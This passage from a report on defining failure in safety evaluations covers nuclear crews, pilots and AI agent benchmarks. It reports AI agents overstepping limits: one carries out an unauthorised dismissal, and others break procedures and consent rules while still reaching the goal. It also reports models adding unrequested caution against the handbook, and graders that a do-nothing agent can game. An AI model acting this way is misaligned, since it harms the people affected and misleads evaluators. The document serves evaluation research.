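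To succeed, a crew had to enter the tube rupture procedure, close every steam outlet from the ruptured generator and stop feeding it once it held enough water. They had 20 minutes from the rupture in the plain scenario and 25 in the masked one. The researchers built up the 20 minutes from the steps involved:

- a few minutes to notice the symptoms before the reactor shut down
- eight to ten minutes to work through the first emergency procedure to the step on tube ruptures
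- five minutes to enter the tube rupture procedure and isolate the generator
- a few more minutes for acceptable differences between crews.

The Halden time limits reflected what training staff expected of a crew. Lois and colleagues treated them as approximate and described a crew that missed them as slower than expected. Risk analysts more often define failure by an irreversible change in the plant that makes core damage more likely. The Halden limits resemble the NRC's alternative criterion, a reasonable time.

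Thirteen of the 14 crews met the limit in the plain scenario, with times from 10 to 21 minutes and a median of 15. Only seven met it in the masked scenario, with times from 20 to 45 minutes and a median of about 26. The crews' individual times show how many would have failed under other limits.

| Limit | Failures in the plain scenario | Failures in the masked scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes earlier | 4 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
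| As set: 20 minutes plain, 25 masked | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 2 minutes later | 0 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| 5 minutes later | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The failure counts change this much because several crews finished close together. In the plain scenario, three crews finished within 15 seconds of one another, all between 18 and 19 minutes. In the masked scenario, two finished less than half a minute before the 25-minute limit. Nothing in the study suggests that isolating the generator after 24 minutes is safe and after 26 is dangerous, so the finding that half the crews failed depends partly on the choice of 25 minutes. The finding that masking slowed the crews does not depend on that choice. If both scenarios had used the 20-minute limit, 13 crews would have failed the masked one, and the other crew would have passed by one second.

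The starting event mattered even more than the number of minutes. In the plain scenario, crews took an average of seven minutes to get from the first emergency procedure to the one for tube ruptures. In the masked scenario, they took almost 21. Isolating the generator then took about five minutes in the plain scenario and six in the masked one. Starting the clock at entry to the tube rupture procedure, as in Tindell's 70-minute example, would have left out nearly all of the delay that masking caused. The one crew that failed the plain scenario would also have looked ordinary, because they took 16 minutes to reach the tube rupture procedure but then isolated the generator in a little over five.

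An evaluator who wants to test whether an agent can infer a hidden fault should start timing before the diagnosis. A simulator records exactly when the fault occurred, so the fault is a convenient starting point, but the agent cannot respond until there is a cue. If the delay before the cue varies from run to run, starting at the cue is fairer.

Some of the delay had little to do with the crews' skill. Several crews had trouble with the isolation step partly because a steam valve worked differently in the simulator than at their own plant. An evaluator can look for such delays in trial runs and either allow for them or remove their cause.

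Time was also an imperfect proxy for what the operators were trying to prevent. They are trained to limit the release of radioactivity and to finish before the ruptured generator overfills, because too much water can open a relief valve or even break a steam line. In the masked scenario, one crew met the time limit at 21 minutes, with the generator's level gauge reading 100%. Another crew missed it at nearly 27 minutes, with the gauge at 64%. The gauge covers only part of the generator's height, so the first crew's generator may not have overfilled, but a limit on water level would have ranked these two crews in the opposite order.

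### Completing the two examples

For the tube rupture, a preferred limit is the point at which the crew must change strategy, because a crew who cool the reactor without isolating the ruptured generator end up in a contingency procedure. The NRC's list of these procedures for Westinghouse reactors includes recovery from a tube rupture combined with a loss of reactor coolant. The crew should therefore finish isolating the generator before its pressure falls to the value at which the plant's procedures send them to the contingency procedure.

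Under this limit, a crew who do nothing might never be counted as failing, because they never start the cooldown and so may never reach the contingency procedure. Meanwhile, reactor water keeps filling the generator. The limit therefore needs a second condition, that the crew isolate the generator before it overfills. Both conditions apply to a completed isolation, so the evaluator does not have to add time for closing the valves.

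In the data migration, the company loses its only correct copies when it deletes the old database. That may happen days after the run ends, so the evaluator needs an earlier limit, such as the switch to the new database. Suppose staff make this switch during the run, as soon as the last batch finishes. Before the switch, the company can recover by discarding the new database and starting again from the old one. Afterwards, the new database contains updates that the old one lacks, so someone has to merge the two.

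| | Tube rupture | Data migration |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The crew isolate the generator before its pressure falls to the value that calls for a contingency procedure, and before it overfills | The agent stops the migration before staff switch to the new database |
| Justification | Below that pressure the normal recovery no longer works; an overfilled generator can release more radioactivity | After the switch, the company can no longer simply return to the old database |

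Before the test, the evaluator should run each scenario without the critical action. If the generator takes 50 minutes to overfill and the scenario ends after 40, a crew that does nothing will pass. The evaluator can then lengthen the scenario or enlarge the leak, and needs an alternative limit only if neither is possible.

### Tolerances and interventions in pilot tests

A single limit suits an action taken once, such as closing a valve. But a pilot holding an altitude makes small corrections constantly, and drifting slightly too far on one occasion may not be a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests pilots against its Airman Certification Standards, which include tolerances for this kind of task. The FAA's *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen Incorporation by Reference* (2024), a final rule, made these standards part of the federal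 regulations.

CFI Notebook's *The Checkride*, a guide to the practical test for pilots, lists among the typical grounds for disqualification "consistently exceeding tolerances" and any action or inaction that requires the examiner to step in to keep the flight safe.

If the tolerance is 100 feet either side of the assigned altitude, a pilot who drifts 110 feet once and corrects it should pass, and one who does so on every turn should fail. The examiner has to judge what "consistently" means for the cases in between. An evaluator with a complete log can use a number instead, but must choose what to measure. One rule might fail an agent that spends more than 5% of an hour outside the tolerance, and another might fail one that leaves the tolerance more than three times. An agent that strays once for six minutes fails under the first rule and passes under the second. An agent that strays four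 times for ten seconds each gets the opposite results. The better choice depends on whether harm builds up with time outside the tolerance or comes from each crossing.

An examiner in a real aircraft has to intervene because he cannot let the applicant crash to find out whether an error was dangerous. Likewise, a human supervisor may have to block an agent's command during a test on a live system. But a nervous supervisor will block more commands than a relaxed one, so the failure count depends partly on the supervisor. Blocking a command also prevents the evaluator from learning whether the agent would have corrected itself. The evaluator can reduce the variation between supervisors by listing in advance the commands they must block, such as deleting data that has no backup. Running the test on a copy of the system avoids both problems, since the supervisor can let the agent continue.

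The two grounds also work well together. A pilot may occasionally exceed the tolerance, which is the stricter limit, but must never need intervention, which is the more lenient one. Similarly, an agent that controls the temperature of a chemical tank could be allowed to leave a narrow band briefly but never to reach a specified higher temperature.

### Strict and lenient limits

Tindell advises examination writers to set the limit "for competent applicants, not heroes". By contrast, if the limit in the plain Halden scenario had been 12 minutes, 12 of the 14 crews would have failed at a task that they normally practised twice a year.

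Strict limits also reward haste. Instructors at the Halden crews' home plant taught them that it is generally better to be slow and right than quick and wrong. Under a very tight limit, a crew might do better by isolating a generator before confirming that it was the ruptured one. In the data migration, an agent could meet any limit by stopping at the first mismatch, even though one or two mismatches in a batch are normal. An evaluator who sets a strict limit should therefore include scenarios with no fault and check how often the agent acts unnecessarily.

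A lenient limit, such as one set at the moment of harm, has the opposite weakness. It passes a crew who act with ten seconds to spare, even though they would have failed if the leak had been slightly larger. The evaluator could move the limit earlier, but adding a scenario with a larger leak is usually better. The new scenario directly tests whether the crew can cope with the worse fault, and it leaves the limit where it is justified.

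An earlier limit can be justified when the evaluator does not know exactly where the harm begins. Suppose a simulation predicts that a generator will overfill after 40 minutes, give or take five minutes. A limit of 35 minutes protects against misses but causes some false alarms. That is sensible if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is when the harm is a release of radioactivity.

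A competent applicant is harder to define when the applicant is an AI agent. The Halden limits depended on how long trained people take to read procedures and talk to one another. A software agent might read the same procedure in seconds, so 20 minutes could be far too generous as a standard of competence. A limit based on the generator overfilling would still apply, because the water rises at the same rate whoever is in control. This makes the preferred limits especially useful for agents, since evaluators have no long record of competent agents from which to derive a reasonable time.

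The evaluator also has to decide whether the simulation keeps running while the model produces its next action. If it pauses, the agent can take any amount of time to deliberate without the generator filling any further. If it keeps running, a busy server could make a good agent miss the limit. The test should match deployment as closely as possible, which for a physical plant means that the simulation keeps running. The evaluator should then record the server's delays separately, so that a late action caused by an overloaded server is not mistaken for a slow decision.

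The evaluator should publish the time of each action and the system's state at that moment, along with the verdict. Readers who think the limit was too strict or too lenient can then recount the failures with a different limit, as they can with the crews' times in the Halden study.

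## Using procedural steps to define failure

An evaluator can sometimes tie a limit to the steps of a written procedure, without measuring time, pressure or anything hidden. Under the NRC's procedural boundary, a crew fail a critical task if they leave the procedure that first requires the task without having done it. The examiner only has to know which procedure the crew are following and whether they have done the task, both of which are visible in the control room.

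A software agent's work can have the same structure. Suppose the insurance company in the migration example writes a checklist for each batch, and the last step is to stop the migration if at least three of the 200 sampled records differ. The agent leaves the checklist when it starts the next batch. If it does so after three or more mismatches, it has failed, whatever caused the mismatches.

### Four conditions for a procedural boundary

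Whether this rule also separates safe runs from unsafe ones depends partly on timing. Let *t*ₛ be the time at which the agent completes the step, *t*ₓ the time at which it leaves the procedure, and *t*ₕ the last moment at which the step can still prevent harm. The agent acts in time if *t*ₛ < *t*ₕ, but *t*ₕ depends on the hidden state, so the evaluator may not know it. Under the procedural rule, the evaluator instead checks whether *t*ₛ < *t*ₓ. If *t*ₓ is never later than *t*ₕ, every run that passes has *t*ₛ < *t*ₓ ≤ *t*ₕ, so the agent acted in time.

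The argument relies on four conditions:

- The step prevents the harm whatever the hidden cause.
- The record shows whether the agent completed the step before it left the procedure.
- The harm cannot come before the exit.
- The agent cannot stay in the procedure for ever.

If all four hold, the rule produces no misses. It can still produce false alarms, because an agent may skip a step but return to it before harm occurs, or may prevent the harm in some other way. The NRC allows for late correction when an applicant carries out a single task on request. An applicant who misses a critical step but later performs it correctly will generally still pass, provided the delay has not degraded the system or the plant.

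### How each condition can fail

A run can comply with the procedure and still be unsafe. Suppose the mismatches in the migration come from a failing disk under the old database rather than the conversion program. The checklist still requires the agent to stop. An agent that complies leaves half the policies uncopied when the disk fails overnight. An agent that ignores the checklist and copies the remaining policies before then is safe, but its run counts as a failure under the rule. The checklist's author chose a step that suits one cause of the mismatches but not another cause with the same symptom. Symptom-based procedures reduce this problem by using steps that suit every likely cause, but their authors still have to identify those causes.

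The record may not show whether the agent completed the step. If the log contains the agent's request to stop the migration but not the job's response, the agent can pass while the job keeps running. Steps that consist of looking at something are even harder to verify. The NRC does not accept "observing the performance of a system" as a standard for a critical task, because an examiner cannot measure it. Similarly, a log can show that an agent opened the comparison results, but not that they influenced what it did next. The evaluator can instead require a visible act, such as entering the number of mismatches on the checklist.

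A slow crew may also come to harm the plant while still working through the tube rupture procedure, by letting the generator overfill. If failure is defined as leaving the procedure, this crew has not failed, so the evaluator still needs the limit on overfilling from the worked example.

An agent that never leaves the procedure never reaches the limit. It might compare the same batch repeatedly until the run ends. The simplest remedy is to count the end of the run as an exit.

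A crew can also avoid failing by never entering the procedure. The operators at Palo Verde missed the diagnosis twice, but if failure were defined at the exit from the tube rupture procedure, they could not have failed until they had entered it. A test of diagnosis therefore also needs a time limit that starts at the cue.

The conditions are easiest to meet when the exit is the dangerous action. For example, the evaluator could require the agent to compare every record before deleting the old database. The deletion appears in the log, and the loss that the comparison is meant to prevent cannot happen until the deletion. An agent that never deletes anything has not caused that loss, although it has not finished the job.

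### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies procedural rules to aircraft emergencies. A pilot's operating handbook includes emergency checklists for one type of aircraft. The researchers used the handbooks for the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44-180 to write 73 tasks, such as restarting an engine or putting out an electrical fire. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, who works the switches and levers while the captain flies.

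The model can read the instruments and can read and set the controls, but it cannot read or set hidden variables such as whether an engine is on fire. These variables change only after the model has taken the actions the handbook requires. In the electrical fire tasks, for example, the fire goes out only if the model has switched off the power, including the standby battery.

Each task has goals for the final state, some of them critical, and safety constraints on the whole run. The 73 tasks have 259 constraints in total, each based on a clause in a handbook. Some forbid an action under certain conditions, such as opening the cabin vents before a fire is out. Others forbid a setting throughout the run, such as a speed below 56 knots in the Piper with one engine out. A few require an early action, such as setting the best glide speed within the first few actions after an engine failure.

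The researchers enforce the order of actions in two ways. If a system needs earlier steps to work, a later action has no effect in the simulator until the model has taken them. If the order matters for safety, an out-of-order action takes effect but counts as a violation. Any order that breaks no constraint is acceptable.

A model that breaks a rule fails even if it later corrects the mistake, for example by closing vents it opened during a fire. It gets no warning that it has broken the rule. Similarly, when an applicant's own actions create a challenge to plant safety, the NRC counts the challenge as a critical task whatever the applicant does afterwards to reduce it. The goals concern only the final state, however, so a model can go back and complete a forgotten step. The run ends when the model submits its work, or after 48 turns if it never does.

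Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models three times on every task. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal and broke no constraint.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs that broke a safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 9.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 3.7% |
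| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.2% | 8.2% | 14.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 13.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 11.0% | 18.7% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 2.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 5.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 20.1% |

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs but completed only 39 of the 73 tasks in all three runs. In 31% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some of its three runs and failed in others. When a model omitted a step in a failed run, it carried out the same step in another run of the same task 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. An evaluator who ran each task only once could therefore easily mistake an unreliable model for one that knew the procedure, or for one that did not.

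The ranking also depends on what counts as failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Max had almost the same success rate, but Qwen3.7-Max broke safety constraints in 21 of its 219 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in one run. If failure meant only breaking a constraint, Gemini 3.5 Flash would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol.

Across all 12 models, the choice of definition changes the failure rate more than fivefold.

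| Definition of failure | Failed runs out of 2,628 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed any goal or broke any safety constraint | 1,604 | 61% |
| The model missed a critical goal | 516 | 20% |
| The model broke a safety constraint | 296 | 11% |

Only 20 runs reached every goal but broke a constraint on the way. The other 276 unsafe runs were also incomplete. A rule that failed a run for either missing a critical goal or breaking a constraint would fail between 536 and 812 runs, depending on how many runs did both. At least 792 runs, or about half of all the failures, therefore failed only because the model left a less important item in the wrong position. An evaluator who reported the 61% without this breakdown would mislead readers about how often the models endangered the aircraft.

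One electrical fire run shows how a single omission can lead to violations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched off the main power and used the extinguisher but left the standby battery armed, treating this as normal, and the fire kept burning. The model checked the warning panel five times and saw the fire warning each time, but reasoned that the light might stay on until someone reset it. It then opened the vents, restored the power and submitted its work. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on any of the ten electrical fire tasks.

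### Testing agents without the written procedure

Yuan and colleagues did not give the models the handbook procedures or a tool for looking them up. They instructed each model to recall the standard procedures and complete every applicable step, even after the instruments had returned to normal. The results therefore depend on both knowing the procedure and carrying it out, so they cannot show how often the same models would fail if given the checklist.

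Aircraft crews do not rely on memory alone. The Cessna handbook prints in bold the immediate actions that pilots should memorise, which implies that they can read the rest. Testing a model without the handbook is fair if it will be deployed that way, but a developer could easily supply the handbook.

The omission also weakens the procedural boundary, because a step can serve as a cue only if the agent can read it. Without the handbook, the model has no instruction to turn the cabin heat back on after an electrical fire. In 24 failed runs, three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers analysed kept the heat, the standby battery or the radios and navigation equipment off once the fire was out, because they thought this was safer. Their reason was sensible, but they were wrong by the handbook, whose steps for restoring power apply when the pilot needs electricity to reach a landing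 place.

Better models only partly overcame such misunderstandings. The researchers identified four kinds of emergency in which at least three of the four models gave the same mistaken reason for deviating. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of those four models, succeeded in 40% of its runs on these emergencies, but in 80% of its runs on a comparison group of tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. General knowledge of aircraft does not include the details of a particular handbook, so giving the models the handbook's text might help most on these tasks.

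The simulator is also limited because its responses come from the same handbooks as the grading rules, so following the handbook always works. In a Piper engine fire, for instance, three models closed a cooling flap to starve the fire of air, although the handbook says to open it. The simulator can show that they deviated, but not whether closing the flap would have made the fire worse, because it has no independent physics. It also cannot reveal an error in the handbook.

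### Required and prohibited outcomes

In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents written rules. They built 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short, for example to deal with the day's unread emails, and the agent has to find the handbook among the company's files and work out which rules apply.

Programs grade the files, messages and calendars the agent leaves behind against 824 criteria. Of these, 592 describe outcomes the handbook requires and 232 describe outcomes it prohibits. In one task, the agent must schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events. The criteria require the right interviews at the right times and exactly 286 events at the end, so an agent that adds a fourth meeting fails.

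Pairing prohibitions with required outcomes prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing, which breaks no prohibition, or by doing everything anyone asks, which may produce every required outcome. In some tasks the correct response is to stop. For example, one handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but the inbox contains an order from a vice-president to dismiss someone immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for an authorisation from either named person, found none and went ahead anyway.

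Under strict grading, a run fails if it fails any one criterion. By that standard, the best of the 30 model configurations on the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of its runs. Having the procedure was not enough to make agents follow it, though the tasks are too different from the cockpit emergencies to compare the rates.

If the evaluator tolerates one failed criterion, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rises from 21.9% to about 46%, so roughly a quarter of its runs failed exactly one criterion. Panavas and colleagues argue that this criterion was often an important control, such as an approval. An evaluator who tolerates any single failure treats a wrong column heading and an unauthorised dismissal alike. Evaluators would do better to decide in advance which criteria are safety-critical and tolerate failures only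 in the others.

These programs check the state after the run, so they can miss a temporary change that the cockpit constraints would catch. A sent email stays in the mailbox, but an agent could overwrite a salary in a spreadsheet and then restore it before finishing. If someone might act on the wrong salary in the meantime, the evaluator also needs to check the trajectory.

### Deriving checks from a manual

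Writing such rules by hand takes a long time, and the writer can misread the manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them. In its main example, a company's manual tells staff to check the stockroom before buying equipment. If a requested monitor is in stock, the rules require the agent to look up the inventory before assigning someone to fetch the monitor, and forbid it from creating a purchase order. Other rules can require one tool call to come before or after another, so they work like procedural boundaries in which the exit is the next action.

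Because the checks may be wrong, the language model also writes a separate description of the manual, stating when the agent may use each tool and what changes as a result. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the description with the checks. It looks for a sequence of tool calls that passes every check but violates the description, which suggests that a check is missing. It also looks for a sequence that the description allows but a single check rejects, which suggests that the check is too strict. The language model proposes a repair, and the solver compares them again. If a few rounds do not resolve the conflict, a person reviews it.

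This process produced 285 tasks in six domains from 703 candidates. The manuals included an airline cabin safety guide and a guide to being a doctor in a video game. Anand and colleagues read all the accepted tasks, removed a few with faulty checks and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the description. Since the same model wrote both from the same text, it could still have misread the text the same way each time. The solver also considered only sequences of up to 16 tool calls, so it could miss a conflict that appears later.

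The solver can find a disagreement between two readings of a manual, but it can't find a mistake in the manual itself. If the manual wrongly put assigning the stockroom worker before checking the inventory, both readings could contain the same error.

In tests of six models, 76% of the 10,895 failed checks were due to required tool calls that the agent did not make. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, reports a similar result. In 2,640 runs of tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of runs but met the full standard in only 66.8%. An evaluator who listed only forbidden actions would have missed 644 of the 876 failures.

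### Successes reached by breaking the procedure

Grading by outcome alone has the opposite problem, because an agent can reach the required outcome in a forbidden way. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this corrupt success. Several other studies from 2026 counted how often it happens.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 runs. The share of successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases (81.6%), but broke a rule in 36% of them.

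The gap can be much larger. *CXBench* (2026) tests seven models on customer service in regulated industries, with 20 tasks per industry. In banking, 132 of 140 runs (94.29%) reached the right outcome, but only 8 (5.71%) also followed the process. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that guides agents through company policies. In its telephone support runs, 142 of 160 succeeded, but 52 of those 142 broke the procedure even with the system's guidance.

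But *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found a setting where corrupt success was rare. In two sets of runs on simulated airline customer service, 11 of 341 successful runs broke a rule. The airline grader compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change usually makes the run fail. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of agents that use tools, 71 of 570 successful runs broke a rule.

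| Test | Runs that reached the outcome | Of these, runs that broke a rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit emergencies, Yuan and colleagues | 1,044 | 20 | 2% |
| Airline service, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | 341 | 11 | 3% |
| AgentDojo, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | 570 | 71 | 12% |
| Patients' cases, *BABA-Bench* | 921 | 254 | 28% |
| Telephone support, *PolicyGuide* | 142 | 52 | 37% |
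| Banking, *CXBench* | 132 | 124 | 94% |

The shares range from 2% to 94% largely because the tests define outcomes and rules differently. In the cockpit, the required outcome includes so many switch positions that a model that reaches it has usually followed the procedure. In banking, an agent can apparently get the right result while skipping most of the process. The share also varies by agent. In a separate set of airline runs by the model Gemma 4 26B without safeguards, 17 of 98 successes broke a rule, compared with 11 of 341 in the other runs. None of these figures is a general rate of corrupt success.

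The rules also differ in importance. In *BABA-Bench*, 82% of the incidents involving permissions concerned the patient's consent. Sharing someone's medical details without consent harms them even if the case ends well. By contrast, *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of violations in agents' records, counted 449 instances in which Claude wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the system's instructions forbade. Breaking that rule doesn't necessarily affect the outcome.

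Breaking some rules may or may not be a safety failure, depending on how the agent broke them. One rule in *CXBench* requires an insurance agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 runs that succeeded without following the process. If an agent completed both steps in the wrong order but disclosed nothing until it had finished them, it probably harmed no one. If it never read the summary, it may have relied on a guess. The evaluator should separate these cases, and count a broken rule as a safety failure only if the rule meets the criteria for a critical task.

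### Arguments for and against procedural standards

The main advantage of a procedural standard is that the evaluator can apply it without ever learning the hidden state. Two graders who apply the same rule to the same log should reach the same verdict, and the developer can agree to the rule before the test.

Writing the rule still takes judgement. For *PolicyGuide*, two researchers separately turned the same policy and support manual into rules, then had to discuss where their versions differed. This procedure is worth copying because the disagreements show where the manual is ambiguous. If two careful readers cannot agree on what a step requires, an agent should not fail for choosing the wrong reading.

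A procedural standard also reduces the role of luck. One task built by Panavas and colleagues involves asking an insurer to approve a treatment. The handbook requires a laboratory result less than six months old, and the result on file is one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file. A result one day past the limit is probably as informative as one just within it, so this request may have done no harm. But the model would have sent the same request if the result had been five years old. Checking whether the model followed the rule exposes this carelessness, which an evaluator who waited for harm would have missed.

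Critics can reply that such a standard rewards compliance for its own sake. The handbooks support this objection because the researchers varied details between tasks, including whether a laboratory result stays valid for six months or twelve. The same request can therefore be a violation in one task and correct in another, even though the patient's condition is the same. The test directly measures whether the agent obeys the handbook it is given.

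Obedience of this kind has some value, because an agent usually knows less than the people who set the limit and has no authority to change it. It becomes dangerous when the agent has good evidence that the rule does not fit. Some of the handbook tasks include such cases. In these, a newer instruction from the handbook's author overrides the text, and an agent that follows the old version fails. A fair task would be harder to write if nobody had authorised the exception, as in the failing disk example, because the evaluator would have to specify how much evidence justifies breaking the rule.

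The NRC leaves some room for judgement here. In a test of a single task, an applicant can fail despite completing every critical step, but the examiner has to justify the grade. Examiners can also recommend failing an applicant with a passing score who made an error with serious safety consequences. This requires a detailed justification and written agreement from NRC headquarters staff. Agent evaluators could adopt a similar override, as long as they publish each use of it. Otherwise, they would lose the advantage of having agreed on the rule beforehand.

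The more serious objection is that any error in the manual becomes an error in the procedural standard. An agent that follows a faulty procedure passes every time, and more runs only make the result look more certain. Evaluators can best answer this objection by testing the procedure before the agent. They can have a script carry out every step correctly for each hidden cause, in a simulator whose behaviour does not come from the manual. If the script loses the data or uncovers the core, the procedure needs correcting before the agent is tested. Without such a simulator, the objection remains, and evaluators can claim only that the agent followed the procedure.

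An evaluator who knows the ground truth should record two verdicts for each run, one on compliance and one on safety. If the agent followed the procedure but the run was unsafe, that suggests a fault in the procedure. If the agent deviated and the run was safe, the evaluator should look more closely, because the agent may have been lucky or may have found a better method. Repeating the scenario with a different hidden cause can help tell these apart, since a lucky deviation is less likely to work again.

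## Using observable proxies and measuring their error

Many tasks have no written procedure to grade against, and following a procedure does not guarantee safety. To judge whether a run was actually safe, an evaluator then needs a proxy for the hidden state and needs to know how often the proxy is wrong. Its error rates follow from its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe runs it passes. A proxy with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 misses one real failure in ten and raises a false alarm on one safe run in twenty.

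Evaluators can measure these numbers only where they know the ground truth. Researchers have tried to measure them for instrument readings, early signs of harm, the final records of a software environment, and language models that read the transcript.

### Instrument readings

A reading can serve as a proxy when the hidden state causes it. In a pressurised water reactor, the hidden state is the temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Thermocouples above the core provide the proxy by measuring the temperature of the steam and water leaving it. If they detect steam hotter than the boiling point at the current pressure, part of the core is out of the water and has begun to overheat. Three Mile Island had these thermocouples, but the crew did not use them during the accident.

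*Effectiveness of Core Exit Thermocouple (CET) Indication in Accident Management* (Nakamura, Tóth and colleagues, 2011) reviews experiments in model reactors, where sensors inside the core supplied the ground truth. In one of thirteen tests at a Japanese facility with the full height of a real plant and 1/48 of its volume, researchers simulated a small leak at the top of the vessel with the high-pressure emergency pumps disabled. They planned to start cooling the system through the steam generators when the core exit thermocouples reached 623 K (350°C). According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary, *Reactor Instruments to Prevent PWR Severe Accident*, the thermocouples first showed superheated steam 70 seconds after the core began to overheat, and took another 160 seconds to reach 623 K. The core became so hot that the researchers had to end the test early.

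The reading lags because steam rises slowly from the core and loses heat to the colder metal above the fuel. An evaluator can allow for a regular lag. In most of the 13 tests, the core began to heat up at 0.76 × *t*^1.027 seconds, where *t* is the time in seconds at which the thermocouples began to heat up. This formula was accurate to within 6%. For example, if the thermocouples began to heat up at 1,000 seconds, the core had begun at about 916 seconds.

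But in two of the tests the thermocouples did not register the heat-up. In one, water falling back towards the core kept them cool. In the other, they responded only after the researchers opened a relief valve, which drew more steam past them. Adjusting for lag cannot correct a reading that does not change. Nakamura and colleagues therefore treat superheated steam as firm evidence that the core is overheating, but do not take its absence as evidence that the core is cool.

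The two tests in 13 do not give a miss rate for real reactors, because the upper part of the model vessel is only about a twelfth as wide as a real one, and falling water is more likely to wet the thermocouples than in a real reactor. The core heated up in all 13 tests, so they provide no information about false alarms.

### Early signs of harm

Crashes are too rare for most driving tests to measure directly, so researchers count events that often precede them. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. The calculation assumes that both drivers keep their speed and direction. *HERMES* (2026) points out that this is often untrue at urban intersections, where people turn, brake and give way. An encounter with a short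 time to collision can therefore end safely because someone brakes.

*Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) tested the measure on 85 rear-end conflicts recorded in a study of everyday driving. All but one were near misses. The researchers used the drivers' braking to class 28 conflicts as high-risk and 57 as lower-risk. They then looked for a threshold on the measure that would flag all 28 with as few false alarms as possible.

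Flagging every high-risk conflict (a sensitivity of 1.0) required a time-to-collision threshold of 4.5 seconds, compared with the usual 1.5 to 3. At that threshold, only about 35% of the flagged conflicts were high-risk. Roughly 52 of the 57 lower-risk conflicts were also flagged, giving a specificity of only about 0.09. One conflict that helped push the threshold up involved two vehicles travelling fast at nearly the same speed. The gap was closing slowly, so the time to collision was long. The situation was still dangerous because the driver behind might have been unable to stop if the one in front had braked hard.

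These figures are specific to the study. Lu and colleagues chose and tested the threshold on the same 85 conflicts, and their ground truth, how the drivers braked, is itself a proxy for danger. They also included no uneventful driving, where the specificity would presumably be much higher. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a position paper on crash prediction, argues that such measures can reliably rank the severity of events but not estimate absolute risk. An evaluator might use these measures to show that one driving agent takes more risks than another, but not to predict how often either will crash.

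### Final records of a software environment

For software agents, a program can compare the records left at the end of a run with the correct ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer service agents this way. It compares the final database with a goal state written for each task, and for some tasks it also requires certain text in the agent's replies.

The final records may not show how the agent produced them, or whether it did anything. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025), which presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks, reports that an agent that returns immediately without doing anything passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks on τ-bench. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the agent should look up the ticket and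 refuse. This leaves the database unchanged, but so does ignoring the customer.

The ground truth is easy to establish here because the agent never helps anyone. If all its runs count as failures, the grader's sensitivity to this kind of failure is 62% on the airline tasks and 94% on the retail tasks. Requiring specific text does not always solve the problem, because an agent can satisfy a short requirement such as "4" by sending the customer all the data it can find. Before testing any real agent, an evaluator can check for both faults by running one script that does nothing and another that outputs everything.

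A check of the final state can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model has to fix a reported bug, and succeeds if its code passes tests that it cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

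| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions |
| The tests check for extra features | 18.8% | The description covers one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

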